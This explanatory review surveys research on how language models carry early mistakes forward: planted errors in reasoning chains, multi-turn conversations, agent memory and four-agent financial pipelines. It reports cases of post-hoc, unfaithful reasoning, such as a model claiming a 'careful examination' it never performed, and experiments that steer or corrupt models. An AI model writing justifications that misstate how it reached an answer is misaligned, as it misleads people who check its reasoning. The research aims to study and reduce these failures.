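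Models sometimes resist an early error without correcting it in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines cases in which the model never corrects a planted error in writing but still gives the right final answer. The researchers tested whether the model ignores the chain and solves the problem again when it writes the answer. They either removed the question, so that only the corrupted chain remained, or prompted the model to refer back to its reasoning. Right answers still appeared in both cases, especially from larger models, which suggests that solving the problem again doesn't fully explain them.

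That makes it less likely that the model simply ignores the chain, though a chain often restates its question and a model could answer from that. Either way, such a reply confuses someone reading the reasoning, because the answer is right but does not follow from the steps above it.

### Reasoning for an answer already chosen

In the cases so far, the answer followed from an earlier mistake. A model can also settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for steps that rationalize an answer fixed beforehand, and separates this from chains that have gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps.

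In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such reasoning without planting anything. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions, each pair comparing the same two items in opposite order, and told the models to think step by step. One pair asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river. The correct answers are No and Yes.

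Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It also answered No to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

A pair of questions counted as post-hoc reasoning only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions had to lean toward Yes or No by at least 5 points, and the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, such as 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 0.04% with a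 reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens and 1.84% without extended reasoning.

A lean toward No does not prove that the model decided on its answer before reasoning. Changing the order of the items might lead it to recall different facts, and its answer might then follow from those facts. In a typical model, this could explain the roughly half of flagged pairs in which only the facts changed, such as the release date given for the same film, but not the roughly 18% in which the facts stayed the same and the argument changed.

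More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when its budget went from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. With the small budget, it said at least once on 27.1% of the questions that it lacked the information to answer, compared with 6.5% with the large one. Arcuschin and colleagues read some of these replies and found that when the model reasoned for longer, it ended up inventing grounds for a Yes or No.

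Researchers also checked solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upward, and gave the right answer, n = 1. In a new chat, the same model judged that step to be invalid.

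This comes close to a snowballed error, since the model made an unsupported claim that it rejected when asked separately. But the answer that the claim supported was true, so the case does not quite fit the definition. For all three developers whose models were tested, the reasoning model took such shortcuts less often than the ordinary model.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

A more direct approach is to look for the answer inside the model before the chain begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied five ordinary chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

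The researchers recorded each model's activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before its own text. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer Yes, and separately for those it answered No. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

w = average activation before a Yes − average activation before a No.

To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how closely the activation pointed along w. They scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Yes question ranks above a randomly chosen No question. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with its accuracy on the same questions.

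| Kind of question | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is the social behavior acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is the sports sentence plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does the conclusion follow logically? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The prediction was weakest for the logic questions, where reasoning helped most. This suggests that the model worked out many of those answers while writing. On the first two kinds of question, reasoning did not improve accuracy, and the answer was almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning began.

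Cox and colleagues then added a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote, to push it from a right answer to a wrong one. This often worked, and it changed answers more often than a random push of the same size did. In one sports question, the model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and reasoned from that to the wrong answer. In other cases it stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow. With stronger pushes, more of the replies combined false premises with a conclusion that did not follow.

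In both the Messi sentence and GPT-4's factorization of 9677, a model writes a falsehood that fits a wrong answer. In the Messi case, however, the model had not yet written the wrong answer. A model may therefore still write reasoning to fit an answer even when the Yes or No comes at the end of its reply. But the push was artificial and continued while the model wrote the final answer, so part of its effect may have been on that last token and not on the reasoning.

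A model's answer can also be predictable before the model has settled on it. When the researchers replaced Gemma 2 9B's reasoning on the sports questions with dots, it changed 52% of its answers, even though the AUC for predicting its answers to those questions was 0.956. The activation before the reasoning may contain information about the question that points toward the eventual answer, while the model still needs the written steps to get there.

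In other tasks, decisions form much later. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that must decide whether to act or hold back, used activations from several points along the chain to predict the decision. Up to three quarters of the way through, the AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68, no better than a prediction from the text alone. At the end it rose to 0.976, but this could also be because activations recorded after the reasoning can contain what the model has just written.

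### Misled or merely decorated

In the pencil example, correcting line 2 changes the answer, because the answer depends on that line. If a model has already settled on 64, it may just reach 64 another way after line 2 is corrected. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gives clear examples of this. Models had to write the reasoning behind a student's known wrong answer. In one example, the model correctly worked out 18 and then arbitrarily changed the calculation to get the required 36. In another, it correctly got 10 and then subtracted something for no reason to reach 4.

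Checking each step can prevent a wrong answer when an early mistake would otherwise lead to one. If the model had already settled on a wrong answer and the chain of thought only justifies it, checking removes the bad justification but may leave the answer unchanged.

To tell which kind a chain is, researchers can remove it and check whether the answer changes. When Cox and colleagues replaced correct chains with dots, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question type. They also replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, every model then changed more than half of its answers, even though the answers could be predicted almost perfectly before any reasoning.

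So a model can need no reasoning to reach an answer and still abandon that answer for a bad argument planted in its chain of thought. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly kept the same answer with and without reasoning when their initial belief was strong, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when it was weak. An unchanged answer is therefore a poor measure of unfaithful reasoning.

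### Have reasoning models solved the problem?

There is reasonable evidence that reasoning models and the largest models are less prone to building on early mistakes. Reasoning models had small blind spots in Tsui's tests and rarely gave contradictory answers to Arcuschin and colleagues' reversed questions. Cox and colleagues had little success when they tried to push one reasoning model into changing its answers. Planted mathematical errors did little or no harm to the largest models' performance.

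The claim is probably right for a short slip in a problem well within the model's ability. It does not hold for a long wrong argument that looks finished. After such arguments, Yang and colleagues' models recovered at most half of their normal accuracy. Those models date from early 2025, and most had learned to reason by imitating R1's text, so stronger models may do better.

Leading closed models are harder to examine because outsiders cannot insert text into their reasoning. Liao and colleagues therefore put the faulty first step in the user's message for OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results did not match those for the open models, and the researchers advise against using this version of the test to measure self-correction.

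Correct reasoning does not always lead to a correct answer. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) classified errors that models made only with their thinking mode switched on. The most common were overanalyzing the question and applying a rule where it did not belong, but in some cases the model reasoned correctly and then carried out its conclusion incorrectly.

*Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested models on questions that lacked information needed to answer them. GPT-4o marked the first step in each model's reasoning that expressed doubt about whether the question could be answered. Most of the reasoning models expressed this doubt very early in the chain, but they stuck to it in only a very small share of cases.

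## Early mistakes in long conversations

Chat software sends the model the whole conversation with every new message, so the model rereads its first reply when it writes its fifth. If the first reply contains a mistake, the model may build on it for the rest of the conversation.

In conversations, models can also make a kind of mistake that did not arise with the prime number questions, because people often leave details out of their first message and the model fills the gaps with guesses. The model could not recognize a wrong guess in a new session, since only the user knows the missing details. When the user later supplies them, the model has to discard the guess and everything based on it.

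### One task in several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks they often solve when they get all the information at once, but spread the information over several messages. In one example, Jay needs 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. Later messages add the snowball fight, the rate of 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. Before that last message, the best available answer is 3 hours. A model that then solves the whole problem again gets 5 hours. A model that adjusts its earlier answer might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours, that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, and that the answer is 4.2 hours. This wrong answer,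 an invented example, leaves out the snowballs that melt during the extra time.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces of the task and revealed at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation so far. The model under test was not told that the task was incomplete. Whenever it gave a complete answer, the software scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the user had no pieces left.

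The 600 instructions came from six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, issuing commands to software tools, solving school mathematics problems, writing captions for tables, and summarizing about 20 documents. The 15 models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each combination ten times, which produced more than 200,000 conversations in the main experiment. They checked 200 conversations by hand and found that mistakes by the simulated user or the scoring software affected the outcome in about 2% of them.

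Every model did worse on every task when the information arrived in pieces. On average, the models lost 39% of their one-message score, according to the paper's abstract and main results table. A figure caption gives 35%, and the introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a loss of 28%. Losses for individual models ranged from about 34% to 50%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%, so reasoning before each reply did not prevent the drop.

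To test whether breaking up an instruction damages it, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, and the models kept about 95% of their original score. They also tried two remedies that repeat the user's information, testing them with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on four of the tasks.

| Condition | What the user sends | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | the original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
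| Concat | all the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | one piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | one piece per turn, then all of them again in a last message | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | one new piece per turn, plus all the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

In this table, "Snowball" refers to the user's growing messages, not to snowballed errors. Snowball closed 31% of the gap between Sharded and Full for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Recap closed about half the gap for each model, but it requires knowing which message will be last.

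### Lost ability or lost reliability

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts, using the ten scores that a model obtained on the same instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores,

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude is close to the model's best result, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. When the model received information in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Scores for good and bad conversations about the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

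Aptitude and unreliability are hard to separate on four of the six tasks, because those tasks are scored only as right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in ten runs out of ten when it gets one message, but in six out of ten when it gets several. Its 90th percentile score stays at 100 and its 10th percentile score drops from 100 to 0. The entire loss counts as unreliability, although the model has also become worse at the problem in the ordinary sense. On these tasks, measured aptitude falls only when nearly every run fails.

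Still, the spread between runs is informative, since the same model with the same facts sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Making sampling less random by setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on one-message tasks from 17.8 points to 2.8. It hardly helped in the divided version, where unreliability was still 29.7 points even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. The researchers suggest that a single different token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation, and that models do not become fully predictable even at zero temperature.

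### What the earlier replies contribute

The comparison between Recap and Concat is the best evidence about the cause. In both conditions, the last message contains all the information, so a model that had forgotten an earlier message could read it again. Yet GPT-4o scored 76.6 in Recap and 90.9 in Concat. The gap must come from the preceding conversation in Recap, which consists of the user's partial messages and the model's replies to them.

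The timing of the first answer suggests that models' own earlier replies lower their scores. In the programming and mathematics tasks, models that offered a complete answer within the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, while those that first answered in the last fifth scored 64.4. Early answerers scored lower even though they had an advantage, since a correct answer at any point ended the conversation with full marks. Models may tend to answer early on harder problems, so the early answer may not have caused all of the difference. On the other four tasks, models nearly always answered in the first turn, so early and late answers could not be compared.

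Answers also grew longer over a divided conversation, and by the end they were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message. Even the correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the model had received everything at once. This would be expected if models revise their old answers instead of starting again and leave in some code written for requirements they had guessed.

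Some of the loss instead occurs because models neglect parts of what the user wrote. In the summarizing task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns.

Spreading a task over a conversation does not always hurt a model's performance. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, they did as well as when they saw it all at once. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation valid, so the models did not need to revise it.

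Laban and colleagues think performance probably drops more in real conversations, because their simulated user is cooperative and always ends up supplying everything the model needs. But the simulated user never says that an answer is wrong, as a real one might, and models often give way when contradicted. The loss in ordinary use could therefore be larger or smaller than in their simulation.

Few of these failures can count as snowballed errors. The researchers never asked a model about its earlier statements in a new session, and many such questions would have made no sense. "Three hours", for example, was the right answer given what the model had read so far. The failures are propagated errors, and they often begin with a premature assumption rather than a false claim.

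### Deleting only the model's side

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, deleted the model's replies from conversations but kept every user message. They put a short placeholder where each reply had been, with a note that the model had already dealt with those turns. They tested Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. On 103 of the divided mathematics problems from the earlier study, removing the replies partly restored accuracy.

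In one problem, John can use 80% of an 80-foot tree. He cuts that part into 4-foot logs, gets 5 planks from each log and sells each plank for $1.20. The usable 64 feet give 16 logs and 80 planks, so he earns $96. Qwen3-4B was given only the tree's height at first. It assumed the tree was a cylinder 10 inches thick and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. In the following turns it used that volume to calculate 35.4 cubic feet of usable wood, 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and earnings of $97.80.

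Huang and colleagues blame the invented diameter, but that assumption alone would have been harmless because it cancels out when the model divides the usable volume by the volume of one log. The wrong answer came mainly from an arithmetic error in calculating the cylinder's volume, which should be about 43.6 cubic feet. Still, the model would not have calculated a volume without inventing the cylinder, and it kept the result through four more turns even though 16.3 is a strange number of logs. With its own earlier replies removed from the conversation, it answered $96.

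A correct reply can also lead to a later error. In another problem, 10 quarts of tea remain after a party and four students drank 1.5 quarts each. GPT-5.2 correctly concluded that there had been 16 quarts, or 4 gallons, at the start. The user then added that 16 students had drunk 2 quarts each. GPT-5.2 recalculated with only the new group, leaving out the first four students, and answered 10.5 gallons. The correct answer is 12 gallons, which it gave when it could not see its earlier replies. Its first answer may have led it to treat the four students as already accounted for.

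### When dropping replies hurts

The mathematics problems are artificial, so the researchers also used 350 real conversations with chat models, each with 5 to 10 exchanges, from the public collections WildChat and ShareLM. They generated a reply to each user message with the full history and again with one of four shorter versions of it. GPT-5 then picked the better reply or called a tie. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts on quality and agreed with 74.

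The table gives the number of models, out of four, whose replies held up with the shorter history, meaning they were either not significantly worse than replies based on the full history or worse only by a margin the researchers considered negligible.

| What the model could read | Quality held up | Stayed on topic |
|---|---|---|
| user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
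| the last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| user messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| nothing but the new message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Deleting all of the models' earlier replies hurt most models, and deleting the whole history hurt all of them. Users often refer to something the model wrote, and a message such as "The second one is not working" is unclear without the list it refers to. About 30% of user messages gave concrete feedback on an earlier exchange, and another 33% referred to an earlier exchange without giving feedback. For both kinds of message, replies written without the model's earlier replies won only about 40% of the comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

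The remaining 36% of messages were new requests that a model could answer without reading anything earlier in the conversation. For these, seeing its own earlier replies made little difference. Some follow-ups, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, also gave the model enough detail to answer from scratch, because the original request was still visible.

The results in the table come from histories with the original logs' replies, many of them by GPT-4 or other leading models, and a small model may gain from reading a stronger model's work. When the history instead contained the tested model's own replies, GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model did better without them, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with the full history. The results also depended on what the judge could see. When GPT-5 saw only the user's earlier messages, it preferred, for each of the four models, the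 replies written from those messages alone. However, such a judge cannot check a reply against the model's earlier replies, even when the user refers to them.

Replacing the full conversation history with one-sentence summaries looks like the best compromise. In one conversation, a user asked two questions about a training method for neural networks. With the full history, the model's answer to the second question was about 11,000 characters long and mostly repeated its first answer. With summaries, the answer was a third as long and addressed the second question.

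The researchers also trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether GPT-5.2 should see its earlier replies. With the classifier, GPT-5.2 kept more than 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% of the tokens. But the classifier's predictions were weak, with an F1 score of 0.61 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1). Much of the saving probably comes from turns where GPT-5.2 does about as well with or without its earlier replies.

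### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, inventions or habits of style that spread from a model's earlier replies into later ones. In their opening example, a user asked GPT-5.2 for a program that plotted data with UMAP, a method of drawing complicated data as a flat picture. The program measured the distance between data points with the Jaccard metric, which suits yes/no data. Later the user wrote "Use TSNE instead", referring to another method of drawing such pictures. GPT-5.2 rewrote the program but kept the metric, which, according to the researchers, the t-SNE routine cannot use. Without its earlier reply in the conversation, GPT-5.2 left the metric out.

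The data had not changed, so a human programmer might have kept the metric as well. Pollution is often hard to tell from sensible continuity, but some cases are clearer. Qwen3-4B listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, although adults narrate both. The user then asked for an abstract of an essay that mentioned neither book, and the model named them again. This may be a snowballed error in the strict sense if the model would have said in a new session that an adult narrates *The Bell Jar*, but nobody asked it in one.

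Correcting a model does not always remove its earlier mistakes. In a conversation about charts for Android phones, GPT-5.2 wrote a program that tried to load parts of a software library from locations that do not exist. The user objected and pasted in the right commands. GPT-5.2 agreed and changed the names of the commands, but kept the nonexistent locations.

In a longer example, a user complained to GPT-4 that a program meant to keep a population of 10 individuals sometimes had only 5 or 7. GPT-4's first repair left 2, the second left 8, and the third left 2 again. It rearranged the same two quantities each time and never examined the function that produced the new individuals. The user finally asked for a summary to paste into a new conversation.

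To estimate how common such cases are, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in 150 WildChat conversations. It found pollution in 104 replies (14.3%) across 59 conversations (39.3%). The most common kind, with 39 cases, was continuing with an earlier topic or format instead of following the new instruction. Reused faulty code accounted for 30 cases and repeated false facts for 27. The rate is a rough estimate because the researchers reviewed only some of these cases by hand and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported an average confidence of about 75%.

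To test whether the length of the context alone could be to blame, the researchers replaced the earlier replies in the 96 cases of these three kinds with unrelated text of the same length, taken from Wikipedia or from random programs. None of the new replies had pollution. But this result was almost certain, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was looking for material carried over from earlier replies, and random text about other subjects offers very little to carry over. Comparing the quality of the new replies would be more convincing. In at least one case, GPT-5.2 treated the filler as its own and apologized for having sent "unrelated garbage text".

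### Starting a new conversation

Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one has gone wrong and to state all the requirements in the first message. The user who gave up on GPT-4's repairs had arrived at the same idea. Users can also ask the model to collect everything they have told it, then paste the result into the new conversation.

In the second version, the model writes the summary with its own wrong assumptions still in the context, so it could list one of them as something the user said. In John's case, the summary might include a tree 10 inches thick. The user should therefore read the summary before pasting it.

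### A false premise from the user

The first mistake in a conversation can also come from the user. *MM-Snowball* is a benchmark of 4,992 six-turn conversations about photographs. The first two turns are about what the picture contains. A scripted user then slips a false premise into the third, for example by treating a cheetah as a leopard or something red as orange. The next two turns build on it, and in the sixth the user tells the model to look closely at the image again.

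Accuracy fell sharply from the third turn to the fifth, then recovered considerably in the sixth. The researchers conclude that the models still had the visual information, but that the growing text of the conversation outweighed it. As in the recognition test, a question that directed the model back to the evidence brought out an answer it had not used before. Here, though, the false statements were still in the context when the model corrected itself.

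The sixth turn, which asks the model to look again, may also hint that its answer was wrong. People seldom make that request when the answer was right, and models readily change an answer under criticism. Because the benchmark plants a false premise by design, a model that merely reversed its position would score well. Conversations in which the user's premise was true would be needed to distinguish such a model from one that recognized its error.

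*MM-Snowball* also proposes a remedy that needs no further training. When the model is uncertain, the method strengthens the image information in the model's intermediate layers. When the conversation conflicts with the picture, it shifts the next-token probabilities toward the picture. In the researchers' tests, accuracy fell much less steeply with this method. A conversation without pictures lacks this fixed reference, and the closest equivalent is what the user wrote.

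### Finding the interpretation that went wrong

Deleting every reply also deletes the good ones, and starting over means asking the user the same questions again. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes a more selective method called Loci. It treats a conversation as a search through a list of candidates, such as flights. After each exchange, the assistant records how it interpreted the user, and that interpretation rules out some candidates. A wrong interpretation can rule out the flight the user wants. When the assistant then proposes a different flight and the user rejects it, Loci estimates which interpretation was wrong.

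Suppose an assistant has recorded that the user wants a direct flight, before 6 p.m., for less than $300. In fact the user said "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant understood the opposite. There are three flights:

- A leaves at 3 p.m., is direct and costs $200.
- B leaves at 7 p.m., is direct and costs $250.
- C leaves at 4 p.m., has one stop and costs $350.

Only flight A fits all three interpretations, so the assistant proposes it, but the user says no. Either B is the right flight and the assistant misunderstood the time, or C is and the assistant misunderstood both the stops and the price.

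Loci gives each remaining flight a weight. It multiplies the weight by ρ, its prior trust in the assistant's interpretations, for each interpretation the flight satisfies. It multiplies by (1 − ρ) × q for each one the flight violates, where q is the probability that a misunderstanding would have produced exactly that interpretation. With ρ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, both invented for this example, the factors are 0.9 and 0.05.

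| Flight | Direct | Before 6 p.m. | Under $300 | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fits | fits | fits | rejected | 0% |
| B | fits | violates | fits | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0405 | 95% |
| C | violates | fits | violates | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00225 | 5% |

The probabilities are the weights divided by their sum, on the assumption that all the flights were equally likely at the outset. The score of an interpretation is then the total probability of the flights that it excludes:

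score of interpretation i = sum of P(x) over all candidates x that i rules out.

"Before 6 p.m." excludes only B and scores 95%. "Direct" and "under $300" each exclude only C and score 5%. The scores add up to 105% because two interpretations would be wrong if C were the right option. In general, the scores add up to the expected number of wrong interpretations, which is why the method can handle several errors at once.

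Loci then applies two thresholds. It keeps interpretations below the lower threshold, removes those above the upper one without asking, and asks the user to confirm those in between. With thresholds of 30% and 90%, it would delete the time limit and keep the rest. The assistant would then look for direct flights under $300 and propose B, since it has already tried A.

The result depends on how reliable Loci initially assumes the assistant to be. With ρ = 0.6, the factors become 0.6 and 0.2, and the probability of B and the score of the time limit both fall to 75%. Loci would then ask a question to check the time limit. That seems reasonable, since two misunderstandings are plausible if the assistant misunderstands four times in ten.

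Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on conversations of yes/no questions with inserted errors. At the highest error rate, Loci ranked a wrong interpretation first in 74.4% of the failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative method. A method has more chances to name a wrong interpretation when there are several, so the difference between these figures matters more than how high they are.

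They then let a language model ask its own questions and interpret the answers, so that errors arose on their own. They measured recovery by counting the further exchanges before the assistant proposed the right candidate. Every question, check and rejected proposal counted as one exchange, while deleting an interpretation did not count. Loci reduced the average number of exchanges by 46% to 79% compared with the strongest alternative, depending on which of four subject areas the conversation covered.

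These are large reductions, but the method needs a finite list of candidates, and the assistant has to record each interpretation as a condition that a candidate either meets or doesn't. The user also has to reject a wrong proposal and answer the checks correctly. Loci looks only for interpretations that exclude what the user wants, so it would not find a condition the assistant missed altogether, since the right flight would still be on the list. Open requests, such as the plotting program or the novels with child narrators, have no list of candidates, and a user who doesn't notice an error won't reject the reply that contains it.

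## Errors passed on by agents and pipelines

Loci relies on the user to notice and reject wrong proposals. An agent that works alone for hours has no such user, and the full record of its work may not fit in its context. It therefore writes summaries, goals or notes, which it or sometimes a different model later reads instead of the full record.

When a model reads a note it wrote earlier, the note arrives as input, like a document, and not as part of a reply the model is still writing. The note also tends to keep a claim but lose the evidence for it. A model that rereads a long division can find the wrong line, but if its notes record only that a number is composite, it has no steps to check. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "memorization hallucination" for cases where an agent assumes its memory is accurate without validating it.

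### An agent misled by its own notes

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game Pokémon Blue. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants an item called TEA, which the original does not contain. Gemini mixed up the versions several times and spent many hours looking for the TEA or trying to give it to the guard.

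The first mistake came from Gemini's training, but the report describes how such mistakes can last through what it calls context poisoning. False information about the game gets into many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary, and can take a very long time to undo. Gemini then pursued impossible goals and repeated the same false statements. One of its ideas was to walk into a house and out again, hoping the guard would move.

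For a second run, the prompt told Gemini to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. Gemini avoided several mix-ups with other versions, although the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge. The report gives examples but no counts, and it describes no test of whether Gemini recovered when the false notes were deleted. The role of the notes is therefore plausible but unmeasured.

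### Wrong entries in memory

Experiments that plant errors in an agent's memory give firmer evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested an agent that used Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that reads text and images. When the researchers distorted a stored value, the agent's failure rate was 43 percentage points higher than in a control, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted values were still in memory.

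Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent's memory held no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer.

Many agents update their memory by writing a new version from the old version and the latest events, so a false claim can pass from one version to the next. *KEEPER* (2026) calls this self-consistency bias. The paper tracks each false claim separately, because a claim can persist, return after a correction, or disappear without one.

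*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects an agent's behavior from one that the agent writes into its memory again. In an invented example, an agent's search fails once on a long query, so it writes in its memory that long queries don't work and uses only short ones from then on. When it later reviews its records, every successful search was short, so it writes the same rule again. The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records of what happened but has the agent write new rules for each task and discard them afterward.

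*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates two routes by which an error reaches later turns, one through memory updates and the other through later questions and feedback. Memory updates usually contributed more. Repairing only the memory worked better than repairing only the questions and feedback, and repairing both nearly eliminated the remaining effect.

### Four agents and a false figure

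When one agent's report is the next agent's only source, a claim can change form as well as lose its evidence. *The Hallucination Snowball* examines this in a pipeline of four agents that analyze company finances. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns the results into a 300- to 500-word narrative, and a Reviewer checks the narrative for internal consistency. In the first experiment, all four were GPT-4o-mini with different instructions, and each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's text.

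In the paper's illustration, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses this figure to calculate an increase of 8.3% over the previous year. The Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer, which does not have the filings, approves the analysis as well structured. The paper calls the four successive states of the error raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible.

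For the experiment, a program altered 346 figures in the Researcher's answers to 140 questions. It shifted amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then checked the output of every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the correct figures, and a simple matching program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output of | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by the matching program | Flagged by at least one |
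|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most at the first handover, where raw figures became calculations. It hardly changed at the last one, because the Reviewer rewrote little. In the final reports, neither detector flagged 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%).

The researchers describe these 82 errors as surviving undetected, but some may have disappeared. In a later experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles, 39% of the false figures were missing from the final report without any checking. A detector can't find a figure that the Writer left out, and that figure can't mislead a reader. The 23.7% is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors that were both present and unflagged, and omissions may also explain part of GPT-4o's decline. *Hallucination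 Cascade* (2026) allows for this with a measure that is negative when errors shrink from one agent to the next and positive when they grow.

The paper also gives no rate at which GPT-4o flagged correct figures, so its 72.0% could partly reflect a readiness to flag anything.

Stronger models caught more errors at the first stage, where detection of the same 346 errors ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Wrong dollar amounts were generally harder to catch than wrong percentages, because a large company's costs can be far off and still look plausible. The researchers estimate that Qwen3.5-397B would detect only 60% to 65% of the errors by the fourth stage, but they did not test this.

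### From three escape probabilities to a survival rate

In the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers also placed a check at each of the three handovers. A program compared the numbers with reference values and attached a correction to any that were wrong. The escape probability of a handover is the share of errors that its check missed:

s₁ = 24.6%, s₂ = 48.3%, s₃ = 89.3%.

The paper multiplies these to predict how many errors survive:

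0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or about 11%.

The figure to compare with 11% is 16.2%, the share of errors that survived in the pipeline with checks. The researchers attribute the gap to numbers that the agents had rounded or reformatted, which the program then failed to match. The 11% is not a prediction of the 23.7%, which the researchers counted directly in a pipeline without checks and with a different model in the four roles.

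A more basic problem is that the multiplication assumes the second and third checks catch their usual share of whatever the first one missed. The first check flagged 75.4% of the errors and all three together flagged 76.9%, so the later two mostly flagged errors that the first had already found. The share that got past all three was 23.1%, more than twice the product. Its closeness to 23.7% is a coincidence. Some of those errors probably then dropped out of the text on their own.

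### Checks at each handover

The researchers compared three versions of the Gemini pipeline.

| Measure | No check | One check at the end | Check at each handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, rated from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

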